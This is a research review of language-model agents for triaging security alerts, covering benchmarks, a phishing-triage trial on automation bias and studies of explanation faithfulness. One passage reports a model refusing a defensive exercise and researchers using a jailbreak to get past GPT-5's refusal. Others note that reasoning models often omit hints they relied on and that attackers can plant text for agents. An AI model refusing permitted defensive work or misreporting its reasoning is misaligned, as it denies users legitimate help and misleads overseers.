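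| Web server returned an error for a bad request | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated errors of this kind from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Encrypted connection (TLS handshake) | 3 | 273 |
| Successful email login | 0 | 433 |
| All other rules | 2 | 316 |

A SOC that escalated every alert from the first two rules and closed everything else would catch 220 of the 225 attack alerts with no false alarms. AIDA caught 218 and raised 12 false alarms. The two-rule approach needs no language model and costs practically nothing per alert.

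These two rules were chosen with hindsight. On a busy public website, broken links and badly written programs cause such errors all day, so a SOC that escalated them all would face many false alarms. The rules would also close both privilege-escalation alerts, one of which AIDA caught. But if a two-line filter can match the best agent, a high score on this benchmark doesn't prove that an agent investigates well. It may only mean that the agent treats bad web requests as suspicious. The Strategist's instructions encourage this by stating that in reconnaissance and scanning, the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. The team refined AIDA's instructions on 170 alerts that were not in the test set but came from the same attack and the same four days.

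The five ordinary methods also look worse when compared with the simple filter. GPT-4.1 closed at least 91 attack alerts in a sample where nearly every attack alert came from a rule that never fired on anything harmless. An agent that sees one alert at a time cannot detect this pattern, but it could have searched for similar alerts and counted them.

As a fairer test, Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with unchanged instructions on 337 alerts from a second scenario, set in another simulated company. Only 20 alerts were related to the attack, which went on to password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms, which is evidence that it doesn't merely fit the first scenario. But with only 20 attack alerts, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 76% to 99%.

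The one alert it missed came from a sweep through a web server's directories. The Strategist searched for the exact web address in the alert. Each address appears only once in such a sweep, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge had the same thin evidence and agreed to close the alert. A search for the attacker's machine would probably have revealed the whole sweep. The stricter standard for closure failed here because none of the roles detected that the search had been too narrow.

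The agent can recognise some benign triggers only if it has access to change records, staff roles or perhaps the SOC's past verdicts, however well it searches the logs. Attackers can also manipulate the agent by writing text that it will read, which Eilertsen and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

Tsegai and colleagues also did not compare AIDA with the risk-based scores that Uetz and colleagues tested. The comparison would have been worth making because a scan sets off many alerts in quick succession, which raises those scores.

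### When the evidence comes with the alert

Models do much better when they don't have to find the evidence themselves. SIABENCH, a benchmark by Jajodia and colleagues, includes 135 triage cases, 55 of them real attacks. Each case provides the alert and a recording of about 10,000 network packets that contains the relevant traffic. The agent can examine the recording with any tool, and then has to classify the alert as a true or false positive.

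| Model | Real attacks missed (of 55) | Harmless alerts called real (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

Even GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, missed only 15% of the attacks, although it also raised many false alarms. The obvious explanation is that a model given the recording cannot search in the wrong place. The attacks may also have been easier to detect, because many are floods of traffic or repeated password guesses, which are conspicuous in a recording. The models may have seen descriptions of the two public datasets behind the cases in training, since the datasets date from 2017 and 2023.

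SIABENCH also includes longer investigations, with 229 questions about 25 incidents, and newer models were more persistent on these. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions, typically after four or five failed attempts, while GPT-5 gave up on 0.4% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 1.6%. A model that tries another approach after a failed search should be less likely to close an alert just because it found nothing, but nobody has repeated the ALERT-BENCH analysis with these models to check.

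In ALERT-BENCH, the models found too little evidence and closed too many alerts, but models that are given the evidence can make the opposite error and flag harmless activity. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five models the system logs surrounding an alert, in chunks of up to 400 lines. With a condensed form of the logs, GPT-5 recognised all ten attacks and wrongly flagged 15 of 166 harmless chunks. Gemini 2.5 Pro also recognised all ten attacks, but it flagged 134 of the harmless chunks. The scoring counts an attack as recognised if the model flags any one of its chunks, so a model that flags four chunks in five will almost always succeed. Unusual file names and bursts of activity caused many of the false alarms, and most harmless machines do something odd within a few hundred lines of logs.

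### Results with 2026 models

The strongest models of 2026 do well on guided investigations. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested several on a public training exercise from the software company Splunk. The models had to search the logs themselves to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, two versions of GPT-5.6 earned 92.1% and 91.4%, and Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4%.

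Choosing good searches mattered more than running many. Fable 5 made 309 tool calls in total, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 73.0%. When the team doubled DeepSeek's budget, it made almost 500 more calls but gained less than one percentage point. This is consistent with the ALERT-BENCH result that further searching does not correct an investigation that started in the wrong place.

However, these scores are weak evidence of how well a model decides whether to close an alert. A question about a ransomware attack implies that one occurred. The models received hints after wrong answers, and for 23 of the 31 questions they also received findings from earlier steps. The exercise has also been public for years. When Kassianik and colleagues removed the models' tools, some models still answered a substantial share of the questions, presumably from memory.

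Newer models can also refuse the task. Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of 93 runs of this defensive exercise, apparently because a security investigation looks enough like an attack to trigger its safeguards. Jajodia and colleagues had run into the same problem with GPT-5 and got round it with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards. A SOC shouldn't depend on jailbreaks. It needs a rule that sends every refused alert to a person, since an alert without a verdict could otherwise be overlooked as easily as a closed one.

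With no alert or question to start from, even strong models find little. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave models between 75,000 and 135,000 Windows log records and asked for the exact times of all malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of them on average. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports an average of 46% for the same model, probably from a different measure or version of the test. Kumar runs Simbian, a security vendor that may benefit if customers conclude that a language model alone is not enough. The task is also much harder than triage, because the agent has to find every trace of an attack that no detection rule has flagged.

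None of these tests gave a leading 2026 model a bare alert and asked it to close or escalate. The nearest evidence comes from AIDA. Tsegai and colleagues also ran it with several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the subset with 54 attack alerts. Qwen3.5 9B, small enough for a good desktop computer, caught 50 and raised one false alarm, the same as GPT-4.1. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 but raised 31 false alarms. GPT-OSS 120B, by far the largest of the three, missed 21. The roles, instructions and evidence standard were the same each time, so a SOC that replaces the model inside its agent has to measure again how many attacks the agent misses.

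## Do analysts catch the agent's mistakes?

Every agent described so far would close alerts about some real attacks, so a SOC that uses one needs someone to catch those mistakes. The usual plan is for an analyst to read the agent's verdict and overrule it when it is wrong. That works only if the analyst judges the alert independently, but automation bias leads people to accept a machine's verdict and discount evidence against it.

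*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of military decisions, describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, as when an analyst isolates a healthy server because the agent mistook a backup for data theft. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an analyst passes over a real attack that the agent did not flag. The distinction is less clear when the agent explicitly writes "not malicious", since that is also advice, but the analyst still misses the attack.

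### Microsoft's trial of its own agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial tested a Microsoft product that triages emails reported by employees as possible phishing. The participants were 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails as malicious or not, one at a time, and could not return to earlier ones.

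Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and was told nothing about AI. The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails the agent labelled malicious at the front of the queue. The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had set the order.

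The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders found 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created ten false "not malicious" verdicts and five false "malicious" ones for the analysts to catch. For each false "not malicious" verdict, Bono paired a malicious email with an explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless one. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

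Each queue contained two planted errors, one of each type, along with four malicious emails that the agent had recognised and 19 harmless ones that it had cleared. The agent therefore appeared to catch four attacks out of five, which Bono says is close to what Microsoft has measured on large random samples. The aware group was told that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct, which were the exact rates for these queues.

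Pay depended on both speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Bono multiplied each analyst's accuracy percentile by their speed percentile and paid between $35 and $85 based on the result. Anyone who did not make an honest effort received $15.

### Where the productivity gain comes from

The headline result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that they never see the emails that the agent judges harmless. The commercial product closes those by itself, a rule that Bono calls "resolve-benign". In the experiment the aware group judged all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated the gain from their work on the flagged ones:

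Control group: true positives per minute = p × r ÷ t

With the agent: true positives per minute = π × c ÷ u

p is the share of emails that are malicious, r is the share of malicious emails that the control group recognises, and t is the control group's average time per email. π is the agent's precision, c is the share of its correct "malicious" verdicts that analysts confirm, and u is the analysts' average time per flagged email.

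Bono attributes 83% of the gain to hiding the emails judged harmless, and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, whereas all the emails flagged by a perfect agent would be. If the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, the gain falls from a factor of 6.5 to 5.0. If, in addition, 20% of the reported emails are malicious rather than 12%, it falls to 3.1. Given Microsoft's own measurements, 5.0 is a fairer headline figure than 6.5.

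The formula leaves out the agent's recall, so an agent that closed half of all attacks as benign would score as well as one that closed none, provided that their "malicious" verdicts were equally precise.

Bono reports recall separately. With a perfect agent and the resolve-benign rule, analysts caught 88% of attacks, against 79% in the control group. With an agent that catches 80% of attacks, analysts caught 70%, because the agent passes 80% of attacks to the analysts, who confirm 88% of those. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the shortfall against the control group shrank to four percentage points and was not statistically significant.

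Bono's conclusion that the productivity gains do not reduce protection is too strong. Groups of about 50 people are small enough that a study can easily miss a real difference, and the estimate of four percentage points for recall falls outside the three-point band that Bono suggests is acceptable. Assuming a perfect agent is also optimistic, because the agent caught 11 attacks out of 11, and a sample that small is compatible with a true recall as low as about 72%.

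### The attacks that informed analysts missed

The trial's most important result for oversight is about the planted errors. The table shows Bono's figures, converted to the share of emails that analysts got wrong.

| Agent's verdict | What a wrong analyst did | Aware group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "not malicious" | Called an attack harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| False "malicious" | Called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
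| Correct "not malicious" | Called a harmless email malicious | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Correct "malicious" | Called an attack harmless | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |

When an attack email came with a false "not malicious" verdict, 46% of analysts (about 26 of 56) missed it. Among control analysts, who judged the same kind of email without a verdict, 17% (about 9 of 52) missed it. Each analyst saw only one such email. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 12 to 46 percentage points, so the effect is very likely real, but its size is uncertain.

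When the agent wrongly labelled a harmless email malicious, its verdict had no significant effect on analysts' judgements. The aware group also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group, and Bono infers that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's accusations. This is plausible, although the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Even so, about half of each group wrongly called these harmless emails malicious. By contrast, the agent's correct clearances cut false alarms on ordinary harmless emails from 35% to 14%.

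Accepting a clearance without checking it may be partly rational. The aware analysts knew that 95% of clearances were correct. An otherwise perfect analyst who accepted all 20 without checking would lose four of the 40 available points and save a great deal of time, which counted as much as accuracy. In a SOC, a missed attack can do far more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. But analysts there are also short of time, so they may accept clearances unchecked for the same reason.

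The order of the emails may also explain part of the difference. Aware analysts saw the malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared among the last 20, after most of the other malicious emails, while control analysts could see it at any point. The blind group had the same order as the aware group but no verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. Bono reports what the blind group's results imply for productivity, but not how many of the planted attacks the group missed.

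The planted errors may also differ from an agent's natural ones. They used emails that the real agent had recognised as malicious, and control analysts caught these emails about as often as other attacks. Natural mistakes probably involve emails that look more innocent, which unaided analysts might also miss. The participants were also unfamiliar with the company whose mail they judged, and worked from screenshots and text files instead of their usual tools.

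### Should analysts see what the agent clears?

Bono treats the 46% as a reason to let the agent close the emails it clears without showing them to analysts. If analysts mostly agree with the agent's clearances anyway, Bono argues, reading those emails takes time and adds little protection.

Saving analysts' time is a strong argument for auto-closing cleared emails. In a typical queue, aware analysts would find about half an attack on average by reading 20 cleared emails, compared with three and a half in the five flagged ones. But auto-closure would reduce protection, because it catches none of the planted attacks, while the analysts who missed 46% of them still caught the other 54%.

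The control group points to another option, which is blind review, a second judgement by someone who has not seen the agent's verdict. Without a verdict to lean on, analysts caught 83% of the planted attacks. Bono's error rates allow a rough comparison of four arrangements for one queue of 25 emails, five of them malicious:

| Arrangement | Emails a person reads | Attacks caught | Harmless emails called malicious (of 20) |
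|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 25 | 82% | 7.1 |
| Agent closes what it clears | 5 | 70% | 0.5 |
| Analysts see every email with its verdict | 25 | 81% | 3.2 |
| Analysts see flagged emails with verdicts and review cleared ones blind | 25 | 87% | 7.2 |

These figures are calculated rather than observed, and they assume that blind reviewers of cleared emails would do as well as the control group. That assumption is generous, because attacks would be rarer in the emails they read, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The first row also differs slightly from the 79% in Bono's separate recall estimate. Even so, the table shows that, with an agent of this quality, closing cleared emails under the resolve-benign rule loses about one attack in nine that informed analysts would have caught.

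If analysts do a blind review of every email the agent cleared, they read as much as they would without an agent and raise as many false alarms. A SOC with thousands of alerts could review only some of its closures this way. Still, the trial suggests that time spent rechecking closures gives more protection if the reviewers don't know what the agent decided.

### What practitioners report

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners worried less about false alarms than about attacks that a trusted model might classify as harmless. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

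Participants rated five risks, including invented facts, bias and data leaks, and in almost all the interviews they rated over-reliance highest. They explained that analysts with little expertise trust the model more, that tired or hurried analysts use it as a shortcut, and that people who share a decision with a machine may feel less responsible for it. A SOC manager predicted that someone would skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip another, until the model was making decisions that nobody had chosen to give it. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output.

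Most practitioners wanted a model to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. In Bono's trial, wrong clearances significantly misled analysts but wrong accusations did not, which gives this approach some support. But relying on a person's check could be a weakness, since some practitioners said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others saw the models as most useful to junior staff.

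The interviews record fears and cannot show how many attacks anyone missed. Thurner and colleagues also added over-reliance to the list themselves. They defined it as excessive dependence that may reduce necessary oversight, and that wording probably made low ratings less likely.

Records from a working SOC show a similar imbalance, though they can't establish its cause. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a field study at a large American university, where researchers built a triage agent that drafted reports and left analysts to close the tickets. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and July 2026. They tended either to keep a draft almost unchanged or to rewrite it. Measured by a similarity score, the final report kept at least 95% of the agent's text on 59 tickets and less than 75% on 28.

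| Agent's draft verdict | Tickets | What the analysts did |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | Kept all 38 as benign |
| Uncertain | 40 | Closed 26 as benign, left 12 uncertain, called 2 malicious |
| Malicious | 30 | Called 7 benign and 1 uncertain, kept 22 |

Analysts lowered 34 verdicts, raised two and never questioned a "benign" verdict (some of these counts are derived from the published totals). Many of the corrections were sensible. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign came from one rule about a tunnelling service, and the analysts knew that students on the network often set up such tunnels. In another case, the agent reported that a computer was infected with password-stealing malware because it had found the malware's fingerprint in a reference link attached to the alert. Nothing connected the fingerprint to the computer, and the analyst closed the ticket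 as benign.

Analysts do catch mistakes, at least when the agent is too suspicious. It is unknown whether they would have caught a threat that the agent wrongly labelled benign. All 38 benign verdicts may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody redid the investigations. The researchers acknowledge that the agent's reasoning influenced the analysts, who therefore cannot independently judge its accuracy.

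### Are experts harder to mislead?

A common objection to experiments on automation bias is that professionals doing their own work are more careful than volunteers. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found some support for this. Nine studies in their review reported automation bias and four did not. Most of the nine used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, or gave experts a task unlike their normal work. When experts did familiar tasks, evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The studies also differ in many other ways, so expertise may not explain the difference.

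Direct comparisons between groups also suggest that people with relevant training are less likely to follow an AI's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point and 702 university-educated members of the public to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from an AI in 3.9% of the trials analysed, against 9.0% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% and 18%. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers judged teaching decisions. When the AI's suggested label was wrong, tutors made the wrong choice 66% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%, so even the tutors were a weak safeguard.

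Studies of medical imaging are relevant because reading scans, like triaging alerts, is a skilled search for rare signs of trouble. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, including some for which the AI gave false warnings. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only seven with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without it.

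By contrast, wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists in an experiment on mammograms. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A real product might make fewer or less plausible errors than this simulated one, but the result suggests that expertise doesn't solve the problem, even when specialists are doing their own job.

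The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts estimated whether a measurement lay above or below a threshold. In 560 assessments with AI support, they reversed their initial judgement to follow the AI 67 times. They corrected an error 29 times and abandoned a correct answer 38 times (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but seems to have led to larger errors.

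The more reassuring results leave a serious gap for a SOC, because neither shows how an expert responds when a machine reports no problem. The aneurysm result concerns false warnings, and Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission because participants always made their own identification first. Bono's trial does test how professional analysts respond in that situation, and they missed almost half. Some participants were newcomers, but those with less than a year in security work had recall eight to nine percentage points higher than the others. Bono suspects that they handle more phishing in their daily work, which would mean that practice at the specific task matters more than seniority.

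A more reliable agent may also make analysts more likely to miss its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an agent is right in 999 of every 1,000 alerts it clears, an analyst has little reason to examine the next one. But an analyst who distrusts the agent enough to resist its errors may also dismiss its valid warnings. Cadets and members of the public both rejected correct advice in about 45% of the trials analysed.

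### Judging before seeing the verdict

Blind review is one way to keep an agent's verdict from influencing analysts. A milder way is to show them the verdict only after they have recorded their own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the output and could revise their diagnosis.

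| Radiologists' accuracy | AI shown at once | Judging first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (clearest findings) | 62% | 66% |
| AI right (clearest findings) | 96% | 94% |
| All findings | 91% | 90% |

Radiologists who judged first did slightly better when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right, but with so few participants these differences could be due to chance. The more informative result is that those who judged first rarely used the AI. They revised 70 of 10,560 provisional judgements, about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed. Judging first seems to have protected them from bad advice mainly because it made them ignore the AI's advice in general. Judging first did not take longer, although times varied so widely between individuals that the study could have missed a moderate delay.

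Results with lay participants are also mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite three experiments on having people make their own judgement before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues found that this reduced reliance on wrong advice, Green and Chen found marginal gains in performance, and Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in their own earlier experiment.

People's reluctance to revise their judgements matters less in triage than in a clinic, because a SOC doesn't need its analysts to change their minds. It can compare the analyst's verdict with the agent's and send the alert to another person whenever they differ. An analyst who recognises an attack the agent missed then helps to catch it, even if the agent's explanation would have changed their mind. The drawback is that someone has to settle many disagreements. In Bono's trial, control analysts called more than a third of the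 ordinary harmless emails malicious.

It should also be easy for analysts to disagree with the agent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's errors less often when correcting them took more effort. If analysts can accept a closure with one click but must write a justification to reopen the alert, a SOC should expect few reopened alerts, however accurate the agent is.

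Hiding the verdict does not make a review fully independent, however, because a SOC analyst often sees only the evidence already collected. A radiologist who judges first has the whole X-ray, and Bono's control group had the whole email. If the agent searched the wrong machine and found nothing, a reviewer given the same empty results will probably close the alert too, even without seeing the verdict. Blind reviewers therefore need to run at least some of their own searches, which uses up part of the time the agent saved.

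## What should a triage agent have to explain?

Checking an agent's verdict makes sense only if it takes less time than investigating the alert from scratch, which depends largely on what the agent supplies with the verdict. An analyst can read a well-written paragraph in seconds but may find nothing in it to check. A complete log of the agent's work omits little, but reading it may take as long as investigating the alert.

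### One verdict, five explanations

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a real case from a university SOC. A computer on the network had contacted an outside server, and a detection rule linked the server's domain to a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote access. The agent ran five searches, concluded that the computer probably had malware, and recommended isolating it. The table gives five explanations of this verdict. The rationale and the trail are shortened from the published example, and the other three are invented for comparison.

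| Type of explanation | For this alert | What an analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | Flagged domain +0.60, new destination +0.20 | Whether a classifier relied on sensible signals |
| Counterfactual | Benign if no security product had flagged the domain | Whether the verdict depends on the right fact |
| Written rationale | The domain is a confirmed control server, and repeated connections suggest malware calling home | Whether the argument holds if its facts are true |
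| Confidence figure | 92% | Nothing about this alert |
| Trail of queries | Five searches, each with its raw result | Whether the facts are true, and where the agent did not look |

Feature scores suit conventional classifiers, which turn a fixed list of measurements, or features, into a single score. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP credits each feature with the amount by which it changes the score, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a classifier uses only two features. With neither, the score is 0.10. With the flagged domain alone it is 0.60, with the new destination alone 0.20, and with both 0.90. The flagged domain then contributes:

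[(0.60 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.20)] ÷ 2 = 0.60

The new destination contributes 0.20 by the same calculation, and the two together account for the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. LIME makes many altered copies of the alert, collects the classifier's score for each, fits a simple linear formula to the results, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

Feature scores are less exact than they look. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023) compared methods for producing them on three security tasks and found that the methods differed widely on which features mattered. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) reports a similar problem with a detector that represents system activity as a graph, where slight changes in an explainer's starting values could change which events it highlighted. A triage agent built on a language model also has no fixed list of features, because it reads text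 and chooses its own evidence. Feature scores are therefore better suited to the detector that raised the alert than to the agent that judges it.

A confidence figure can be tested only over many alerts. If an agent is well calibrated, about 92% of the verdicts it gives with 92% confidence are right, but that doesn't help an analyst decide whether a particular verdict is right. The figure may not even be an estimate of accuracy. Tsegai and colleagues instruct the final judge in AIDA, their multi-role agent, to reserve confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports. A high figure from AIDA therefore partly reflects the model's attempt to follow that instruction.

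The trail is the only one of the five that would let an analyst correct the agent's facts. It shows that the agent looked up the server on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses against many security products. Seventeen of 95 products flagged the domain, and none flagged the server's IP address. An analyst can decide whether that is enough to call the domain "confirmed", the word used in the rationale. The trail also shows that none of the five searches examined what was running on the computer, so the agent inferred the infection from network traffic and the domain's reputation. The verdict may well be right, but an analyst would want to know this before isolating someone's computer.

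### Persuasive, faithful or verifiable

An explanation is persuasive if it leads people to accept the agent's verdict, faithful if it reports what produced the verdict, and verifiable if an analyst can confirm its claims without redoing the investigation. It can have any one of these qualities without the others.

Persuasiveness is the easiest to achieve and, on its own, the most dangerous. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24. Participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The study recorded attitudes and did not test whether participants would accept wrong verdicts. Bono's phishing trial suggests that many would, since almost half of the analysts accepted a false clearance that came with a plausible explanation. The trial cannot separate the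 influence of the explanation from that of the verdict, but the explanation did not stop those analysts from accepting the wrong verdict.

Researchers often test faithfulness by slipping a hint into a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but its written reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning is unfaithful. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. These models are still more faithful than models without a reasoning stage. In a SOC, the hint could be a rule name that includes the word "informational", or a colleague's note that an alert is probably nothing. An agent might close the alert because of the note, then write a rationale that mentions only the logs.

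Reasoning can also mislead without leaving anything out. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a model's reasoning mattered. They let the model finish its reasoning many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

importance of a step = share of runs reaching the answer after the step − share before it

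In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the set-up, and later that its error might be in a point's coordinates. The two remarks read almost alike, but the first had no effect on the outcome, while the second raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models beat a simple baseline but did much worse than the measurements would have allowed.

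Those experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so the figures don't carry over to alert triage. They may also understate how faithful a triage agent's reasoning is. Du and colleagues cite earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and an agent has to search a log to find out what it contains. But the agent can still give a misleading account of how it weighed what it found. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, so a SOC that changes its model cannot assume that the new one's explanations are as faithful as the old one's.

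For a single alert, verifiability is more useful than faithfulness. If an analyst can confirm that a backup script caused the failed logins, the closure is right, however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters for predicting what the agent will do next. Suppose an agent writes that it closed the alert because of the script's schedule, but it actually closes any alert from a server with "backup" in its name. An analyst checking the facts in its explanations would find no errors until an attacker took over such a server.

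### What user studies have measured

A correct explanation doesn't help analysts who don't read it. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes adding SHAP scores to a working security team's tools. The team had 11 analysts and a classifier that flagged suspicious PDFs and macros. Over 79 days the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to events for deeper investigation. They opened an older form of explanation in two of the nine events before the SHAP scores were added, and the new one in two of the eight events afterwards.

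The researchers conclude that analysts rarely used the tool and that it did not improve accuracy. Their logs are better evidence for the first conclusion than for the second. Analysts opened explanations in only four events. They agreed with the classifier in three, and in the fourth it had given no definite verdict, so these events could not have shown an improvement. The analysis also excludes the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not promote, and any missed attack would be among those.

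The scores got little use partly because they sat in a separate program, under a menu that analysts had to expand, and some analysts had missed the training. More importantly, the analysts' job was to judge the file, which they could do by looking at it and at other tools, without understanding why one of several detectors had flagged it. The three people who maintained the classifier had more use for explanations, because their job was to find and correct its errors. Participants in the study by Rastogi and colleagues had similar priorities to the analysts. They wanted to see indicators, such as a known malicious domain, along with next steps, and rarely mentioned using graphs of feature scores during triage.

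*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four explanation styles. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each labelled 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. One style combined a confidence bar with a written rationale that participants could open.

| | Confidence | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Confidence and rationale |
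|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The written rationale was the fastest to use, and novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Counterfactuals led to more accurate judgements but took the most effort. The combined style scored highest, although its lead over counterfactuals was not statistically significant.

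The study has no group without explanations, so it cannot show that any of these styles is better than a verdict with no explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also does not report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they were mostly right, the style that persuaded the most people would also have produced the most correct answers. Trust and accuracy rise together across the four styles, as we would expect in that case. A study of whether explanations help people resist wrong verdicts has to include wrong verdicts and report the results for them separately, as Bono did.

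A triage agent may help more by selecting evidence than by explaining it. In *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), 13 people classified network alerts, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. The interface used SHAP scores to show evidence for and against each type of attack but did not recommend an answer. When participants saw all the features, they classified 65.4% of alerts correctly and took an average of 187 seconds per alert. When they saw only the features that an AI assistant had selected, accuracy rose to 86.5% and the average time fell to 142 seconds. When they could switch between the full set and the selection, accuracy was again 65.4%.

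Each participant judged only four alerts per condition, so the improvement amounts to 45 correct answers out of 52 instead of 34. The condition with switching always came last, when people were probably tired. Still, the finding that non-experts did better with less to look at is plausible. The risk for a SOC is that someone who sees only the selected evidence cannot notice what was omitted.

### Fourteen months in a university SOC

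The most detailed evidence from practice comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the field study in which analysts handled 108 tickets with the agent and made its verdicts less severe far more often than more severe. Two doctoral students from the University of South Florida worked as tier-1 analysts in a university SOC for about 14 months and built a triage agent around the team's routine. The agent ran on local models and could search logs, look up devices and their owners, and query reputation services, but it could not change anything in those systems. For the last four months, use of the agent was optional for other experienced analysts. Six used it, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets.

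The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. They coded 30 tickets independently to settle their definitions, then coded the other 78 and agreed on more than 99% of decisions.

| What the analyst kept from the draft | Tickets (of 108) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 | 91% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |
| The recommended action | 74 | 69% |

The 91% reuse figure is generous because it includes 63 drafts that analysts used only in part. Still, analysts reused the agent's text more often than they accepted its verdict, which suggests that they valued it more for collecting evidence and writing it up than for its judgement. In 34 tickets the analyst replaced the agent's recommended action with a recommendation to do nothing, but most of these reports kept nearly all of the rest of the draft.

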